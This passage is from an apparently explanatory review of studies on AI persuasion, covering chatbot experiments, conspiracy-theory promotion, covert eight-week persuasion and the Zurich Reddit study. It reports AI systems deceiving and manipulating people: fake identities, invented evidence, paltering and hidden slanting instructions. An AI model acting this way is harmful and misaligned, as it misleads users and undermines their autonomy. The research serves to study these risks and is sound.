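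The researchers doubt that speech or video would help human persuaders much. They cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In their own experiments, human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. These findings are a reasonable reply to the idea that rapport would have made the humans much more persuasive, but they do not address the difference in pace. Conversations in person might also produce different results.

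The researchers acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, and note that relationships can make text messages unusually effective. In the invented city, a resident might listen to a neighbour who runs a shop in the centre because she knows how he treats his customers and what the charge would cost him. The human persuaders in these experiments were anonymous strangers, and the researchers did not test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople. Participants did rate the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but a pleasant ten-minute conversation builds less trust than years of acquaintance.

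The evidence so far suggests that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to an AI. Lin and colleagues told their participants that they would be talking to one, and the study of the contest with debaters cites work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Unlike a chatbot in a single conversation, a friend or colleague can also come back to a subject many times, answer objections that others have raised in the meantime, and influence what a person reads. Chatbots could in principle do the same with regular users, but the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. In an early study, Velez and colleagues found that stealth persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use had only about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation.

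Finally, people outside an experiment can refuse to talk. Participants could end the chat early, but they had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede in the petition study that this gave the chatbot a degree of "captive attention". Suppose a canvasser in the invented city gets 20 of every 100 residents to talk about the charge and moves each of them by seven points, an average shift of 1.4 points across all 100. A chatbot that moves people by 13 points would match that with 11 conversations per 100 residents, so the canvasser has the greater effect per person approached only if residents are less than about half as willing to talk to the chatbot. Even then, the chatbot could make up the difference by approaching far more people, since it does not cost £140 an hour.

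Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of such effects. But even if the AI were skilled, the difficulty of getting people to listen could explain this. A modest effect would also be hard to detect without an experiment.

Linch describes a case in which AI persuaded people who were not being paid to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts used an older model, GPT-4o, and ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so some of their success came from lies that most human users would not tell. The people they persuaded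 had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, which few voters do.

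## What makes AI persuasive, and does that favour the truth?

AI's persuasive advantage over skilled people in text conversations could come from the models themselves, from knowing things about the person they are talking to, or from supplying more information than a human can type. The cause affects whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed. True claims might have an advantage if AI wins people over with evidence, because there is usually more good evidence for them, but they might not if people are persuaded by anything that looks like evidence.

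The largest study of these causes is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, British adults chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one experiment. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions and its training. They used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and score each for accuracy. On a sample of messages, the scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

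### Size, training and instructions

The effects in this table are in points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. For comparison, a model told only to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points.

| What changed | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.6 | Higher among open models with identical post-training; no clear pattern among companies' own models |
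| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to provide information | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) | +4.9 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same conversational training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and train further. Larger models in this set were reliably more persuasive, but size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers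 could not see what OpenAI had changed between the versions.

A reward model is a second AI model that scores the first one's output. Here it was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind. Suppose a resident of the invented city writes that the driving charge would ruin the shops in the centre. The chatbot drafts 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), the reward model predicts how persuasive each would be, and the chatbot sends the one with the highest score. This repeats at every turn. The chatbot doesn't learn anything new, so any gain in persuasiveness comes only from choosing better among its own drafts.

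Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that this method raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about six points to nine. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a capable persuader without a leading company's help. Companies' own models gained only 0.6 points from the method, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

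The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that have worked for human canvassers did worse than the plain instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". These were deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values. The researchers caution that AI may be bad at these techniques, for example because people find it less empathetic.

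### Personalisation

Many people expect AI to be most persuasive when it has information about the person it is addressing. This idea became famous after the Brexit referendum and the US election of 2016, through claims by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica about tailored political messages.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, working paper 2024, journal article 2025) found some evidence that AI is more persuasive when it has personal information about its opponent. In the study, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received basic facts about them, such as age, gender and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. For example, if a third of people would move after debating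 a human, about 48% would move after debating GPT-4 with the facts. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

In their review of research on AI persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) take this to suggest that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's success. But both leads were over human debaters, and a clear lead for one version of GPT-4 and an unclear lead for the other do not establish that the two versions differed in persuasiveness.

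The levers study directly compared AI with and without personal information, and with far more people. It tested giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and having the reward model use those details to pick replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Personalisation therefore seems to help, but much less than good instructions or post-training.

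Experiments on charity appeals also gave mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both studies, so a persuader with inaccurate data about its audience may do better with a generic message.

These results measure only what a model gains from knowing some facts about a person in advance. Even the versions without personal data were tailoring their arguments to some extent, because any chatbot can respond to what a person types. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies have models adapt to a person's opinions or demographic group. None of the experiments described here gave a persuader months of someone's private conversations, which might reveal more than age and party.

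### Is information the cause?

The instruction to provide information also produced the most checkable claims. Across the eight sets of instructions in the levers study, the number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with the size of the persuasive effect, though with so few sets the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across every combination of model, training and instructions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% of it among companies' own models.

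Newer chatbots may make even more checkable claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a persuasion prompt and issues from the levers study, and reports an average of 2.0 such claims per message, compared with 0.7 in that study. The newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, although nobody has compared the two models under the same conditions.

A correlation cannot show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because a model that makes more claims also writes more and may sound more expert. The second experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came closer to testing this. To try to raise the debaters to the AI's level, the researchers first invited back 43 of the elite debaters whom the AI had beaten and gave them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could read the AI's instructions, see how far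 each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. This removed its lead over the coached debaters (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points) and cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

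The researchers randomly assigned people to the normal or the handicapped AI, so this is good evidence that speed and length together gave the AI its lead. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered, because the handicap reduced words, pace and information at once, and also made the conversations less enjoyable. Still, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

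However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The handicapped AI made about 12 and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments, or people gave more weight to each point when there were fewer of them. The researchers leave open why claims matter. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

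Researchers have also tested the role of facts by removing them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it. An ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the AI to inform rather than persuade. Lin and colleagues also found in their Canadian and Polish election experiments that chatbots were much less persuasive without facts.

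Halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken their effect on conspiracy beliefs. This seems to conflict with the result for the handicapped AI, but the shorter replies had lost mainly friendly and rhetorical material, and still contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from length. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

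Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence against a simple rule that more information makes AI more persuasive. They gave newer models the levers study's information instruction and found no overall gain. In their second experiment, the instruction increased the persuasive effect of Claude and Grok by about three percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations that suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, were more persuasive, but this is only a correlation, and people who were already changing their minds may have prompted the suggestions.

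There is therefore good evidence that AI needs facts and arguments to have a large effect, but not that adding more always helps, especially when a model already supplies plenty.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The fact-checking system in the levers study rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It also made more claims in those conversations (22.5 each, compared with an average of 5.6), and a larger share of them were inaccurate (30%, compared with 16%).

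More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones, and training models to imitate persuasive conversations improved their accuracy without making them less persuasive. Where the trade-off does occur, one possible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of ones it can state reliably.

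The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and the study found little evidence that they were themselves persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

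But people showed little sign of recognising false claims. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". If a false claim works about as well as a true one, a persuader gains little by lying when there are plenty of true things to say, as there are on both sides of most policy debates. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because true evidence for them is scarce.

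### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a study in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 SD in one experiment and 1.15 SD in another, and the change was still there two months later. Many researchers had thought that evidence could not change such believers' minds, so the result looked very encouraging for the truth. But the AI had argued only for the accurate side, so the experiments could not show whether accuracy contributed to its success.

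*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against each person's theory. Choosing undecided people meant neither side started with an advantage. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false. The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

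| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
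| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting the theories and at refuting them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version also argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Participants in both experiments rated its arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it promoted the theory. The researchers suggest this may be because it was agreeing with something participants already partly believed.

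The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion led many people to think the theory might have some truth to it, while refutation led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

Correction also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The conditions were ideal, though, because the correction came within minutes and the second chatbot had a full transcript of what the first had said. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would normally get no such correction.

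In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to refute theories hardly changed, but its power to promote them fell by about two thirds. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model made no real attempt to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. These conversations account for part of the drop. In the rest, the model still had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

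Accurate claims could still mislead, and checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. The model picked out suspicious-looking facts and left out the context that would explain them, a practice known as paltering. For example, it might truthfully tell a resident of the invented city that the mayor met a toll company twice before proposing the charge, but not that the mayor met dozens of other firms about other projects.

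The fourth experiment compared models from four companies. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually followed the instruction and promoted the theories effectively. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of cases and more often argued against it. As a result, people who were supposed to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less. A capable model can evidently resist this kind of instruction, but in early 2026 most did not.

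Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After they heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22. Hearing the case for a theory had much less effect. Even Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by more than 20 points, increased willingness to publish supporting posts by only about nine points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero.

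People may worry about their reputation if they spread something that turns out to be false. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less readily from person to person than corrections do. Even so, a person can vote or refuse a vaccine because of a belief without ever posting about it.

### Does truth have a built-in advantage?

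Conspiracy theories are unusual claims, so studies of questions with a definite answer are also useful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people about subjects such as physics and probability, then had an LLM argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The right answer had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answer.

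Each person discussed several questions with the same assistant, so they had a chance to learn whether it was reliable. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, people did not recognise that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

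This fits Mercier's account of epistemic vigilance in that people do respond to reasons, which is why chatbots that don't offer facts have so little effect. The account fits less well because people judge those reasons by how plausible they sound, and an LLM can make an invented statistic sound as plausible as a real one. Few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

Whatever the AI's instructions, truth seems to have some advantage in the largest changes of mind and in what people are willing to say publicly. Most persuasion studies measure average belief, and there truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. Truth had a clear advantage only when instructions or training held the AI to accurate claims. An operator who wants to spread a false theory will leave out any instruction to be accurate, and the outcome then depends on whether the developer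 has trained the model to refuse.

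## Do these effects survive in ordinary use?

In nearly all experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot. Outside a study, a voter can delete a campaign's text message, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may never give it a reason to bring up politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying participants to talk ensures that they receive the message, so most experiments measure only whether they accept it.

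AI can produce arguments almost for free, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which limits their savings. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues ran the best test so far of what happens when people use a persuasive chatbot for their own purposes. To get registered voters used to their chatbot, they first paid them for four weeks to use it for planning trips, looking up economic data and checking political claims. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences. By the time the persuasion began, participants knew the chatbot better than people in a typical survey experiment do, and their average trust in it had risen from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point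 scale.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI). Another 1,106 used the ordinary version throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

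The researchers chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only where they fit naturally.

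Openings were still scarce. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Members of the group averaged about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in about two of them.

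| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In percentage points, on a yes-or-no vote for $1,500 a month (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect measured in standard deviations is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point effect on the imaginary vote is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building. However, the confidence interval for the vote extends to almost four points, and an effect that large would matter in a close referendum.

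### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The shortage of chances to discuss UBI explains only part of the gap. If the hidden instructions changed the views only of the 60% of the group who encountered UBI, those people moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, which counted only people whose chatbot argued its assigned side. The instructions raised that share by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD.

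Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of one overt conversation. Only 51% of the group heard the arguments, which roughly halved the effect. But if those people had moved by 0.36 SD, the whole group would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers measured. The hidden arguments were therefore also about five times weaker than an overt conversation among the people they reached.

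One likely reason is that the arguments were so brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. People who encountered UBI at all did so in an average of three or four conversations, so they read very roughly 200 such words over eight weeks, about as many as in the overt conversation. This suggests that scattering arguments through talk about other things weakens them. In the overt conversation, people could also raise objections and the chatbot could answer them.

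The effect may also have faded between mentions. The difference between the stealth group and the others was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers warn against treating these figures as causal, because people who talked about the economy that week may have differed from those who did not.

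The researchers found weak evidence that more mentions would not have persuaded people more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The evidence is weak because the two groups differed by only about one conversation.

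A company that pushed harder would also be easier to catch. Even with these restrained instructions, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 SD) and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD). But the group trusted it just as much and did not use it measurably less, so a company might not lose many users over something this subtle.

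Some features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers paid people to have conversations, steered them towards economics, and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. Other features probably made stealth persuasion look weaker. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, and the researchers relied on a system prompt alone, without the post-training that makes models more persuasive. Because the effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

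### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

Records of real conversations suggest that chatbots have few chances to influence people's political views outside the experiment too. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other chatbots between 2023 and 2025. An LLM classified the users' messages, and Zu checked the method against human judgements. Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations, even under a broad definition that included courts, taxes and letters to public agencies. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would touch on politics about 20 times a year.

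In most of these conversations, people asked for information or for help drafting a text or processing a document. Only a small minority expressed an opinion. Elections come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when the midterm campaign was well under way. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000.

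The conversations in Zu's analysis come from people who agreed to release them, tried out models on a comparison website or shared them publicly, so they do not represent all users. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who estimated that 5% to 18% of conversations were political. Nagler and Zu had one source in common, so their estimates may differ as much because of what each counted as political as because of who the users were. Nagler also found far more factual questions than requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

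When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans' political conversations with chatbots immediately became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, according to Zu. They did not become much more frequent, and conversations in other countries did not shift in the same way. A persuader might therefore find more chances to argue with people after a dramatic result than in a normal week.

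### Slanted answers to questions people do ask

An advisor does not need to steer a conversation towards politics if the user has already asked a political question. Velez and colleagues tested a similar situation during the four weeks before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. People who talked with the favourable version ended up 0.168 SD more positive about social media than those who talked with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, or 60% of the original.

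This was about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI, even though the comparison chatbot also talked about the benefits of social media. It also shows that the researchers' way of instructing the chatbot could change opinions when the conversation was about the subject. In a separate experiment, the two models they used, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation.

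The result matters because most political uses of chatbots are practical requests, many for information. A resident of the invented city may never argue with a chatbot about the driving charge, but might well ask one whether such charges hurt shops. A chatbot with a hidden slant could cite three studies that found no harm and leave out the two that found some. This answer would seem normal, unlike a remark about road charges in a conversation about baking.

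It is still uncertain how much slanted answers could influence people this way. Many practical requests, such as asking when the polls close, leave little room for slant. In the social media test, as in a survey experiment, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. People who ask because they want to know the answer might pay closer attention, or they might already know enough to notice what is missing. Nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment that slants the answers to users' own questions.

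### The Reddit experiment

University of Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView in 2024 and 2025. The accounts had to compete with human commenters for the attention of unpaid readers, and still ranked at the 98th percentile. Linch contrasts this with OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments of the kind found on the forum and the same model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

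The researchers had not asked anyone on the forum for consent, and some of the invented identities exploited other people's suffering or experience. One account posed as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this also makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too.

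The ranking is difficult to interpret. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so this was not a controlled comparison like the contest with the debaters. A reply succeeded on the forum if the original poster publicly acknowledged a change of view, which differs from a shift on an opinion scale, and some posters might have changed their minds after any decent reply. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments rather than reporting changes in their own views, so the false identities are only one possible explanation for the gap between the two percentiles.

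The experiment is still good evidence that AI can persuade people in a real online discussion, at least when they went there to hear opposing arguments.

### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat among the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

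Tadepalli treats the result as evidence that AI persuasion does not work outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point gain in the other. Contact from human campaigners also has almost no average effect just before a general election, so human persuasion would probably fail the same test.

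The ads also have little in common with the experiments in which AI did best, because an AI-generated video cannot answer a viewer's objections. Simon reports that in the levers study, a conversation with an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single written message. Viewers may also object to the technology itself. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that distrust of AI is one thing left and right agree on. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor adds that an ad can have a lasting emotional impact even on people who recognise it as synthetic.

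Some campaigns did use AI persuaders that hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used them to make voters feel listened to, although he wanted to restrict data centres and was "personally pretty against AI". Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that such chatbots may give false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

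Tadepalli recounts that one campaign reported replies to its chatbot from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the contest with the debaters, the average shift across all 100,000 would have been about 0.2 points. The real figure was probably lower, because people who reply to a campaign are more likely to support it already.

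We cannot tell from these reports whether the chatbots changed anyone's vote. Finding out would take a randomised experiment like Kalla and Broockman's on canvassing.

### Is AI persuasion weak, or just hard to see?

Tadepalli concludes that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world, because study participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Tadepalli also notes that the covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them had reached hardly any real people. Simon is more cautious, accepting that AI can persuade but expecting its influence to stay limited for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill, because it is hard to get people's attention and change established views. Linch, with moderate uncertainty, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments.

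The evidence supports the sceptics on hidden arguments and campaign messages. The eight-week experiment found a small effect under fairly favourable conditions, and few people who received campaign texts started a conversation. The main weakness in the sceptics' case is that they also rely on not having seen any large effects. A shift of one percentage point, the stealth experiment's estimate for a yes-or-no vote, could not be detected in an election result without a control group. A list of exposed influence operations also leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may well be the more skilful ones.

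How hard it is to get people's attention also depends partly on how companies design their products. When Velez and colleagues added one news story and some suggested topics to their chatbot, the share of people who had encountered UBI almost doubled in three weeks. Personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user and can start conversations themselves, could create many more opportunities to raise a topic. An agent that prepares someone's news summary every morning could bring up the economy before they mention it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that people will eventually be unable to avoid AI influence even if they try.

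Long relationships with people could make AI more persuasive even if its arguments got no better. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts that brief contact with an untrusted stranger rarely changes what people do, but argues that friends and partners probably have much more influence. It also argues that the personal time a persuader can give each person limits persuasion today. An AI has no such limit, so it could have a large effect on people who spend a lot of time with it, for example in a romantic relationship.

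The eight-week experiment provides only limited evidence about this. The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Effects were also larger among people who had used the chatbot most before the persuasion began. But the chatbot brought up a policy about twice in two months, so we can't infer much about a companion that someone talks to every day.

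## Do AI advisors bring people closer to the facts and to each other?

Ordinary chatbot use offers few chances to make hidden arguments, but people who ask a question want the answer. If millions of people get sound and similar answers, a society could become better informed and less divided without anyone trying to persuade it.

### How many people ask

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it surveys get news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Just 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest adults (17%) and among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), whose views a moderate answer could move furthest. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable.

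The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. A larger share, 60%, read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people get answers from an AI without opening a chatbot.

Estimates of how many voters consult AI depend on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults in Pew's October survey used chatbots for election information, mostly to learn about candidates and issues or to check facts. In an AP-NORC poll from the same month, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Checking claims may be more common than researching a vote. In a March poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 24% of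 adults said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen or heard, while 56% said they never used them to learn about politics.

### Are the answers accurate?

Only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*.

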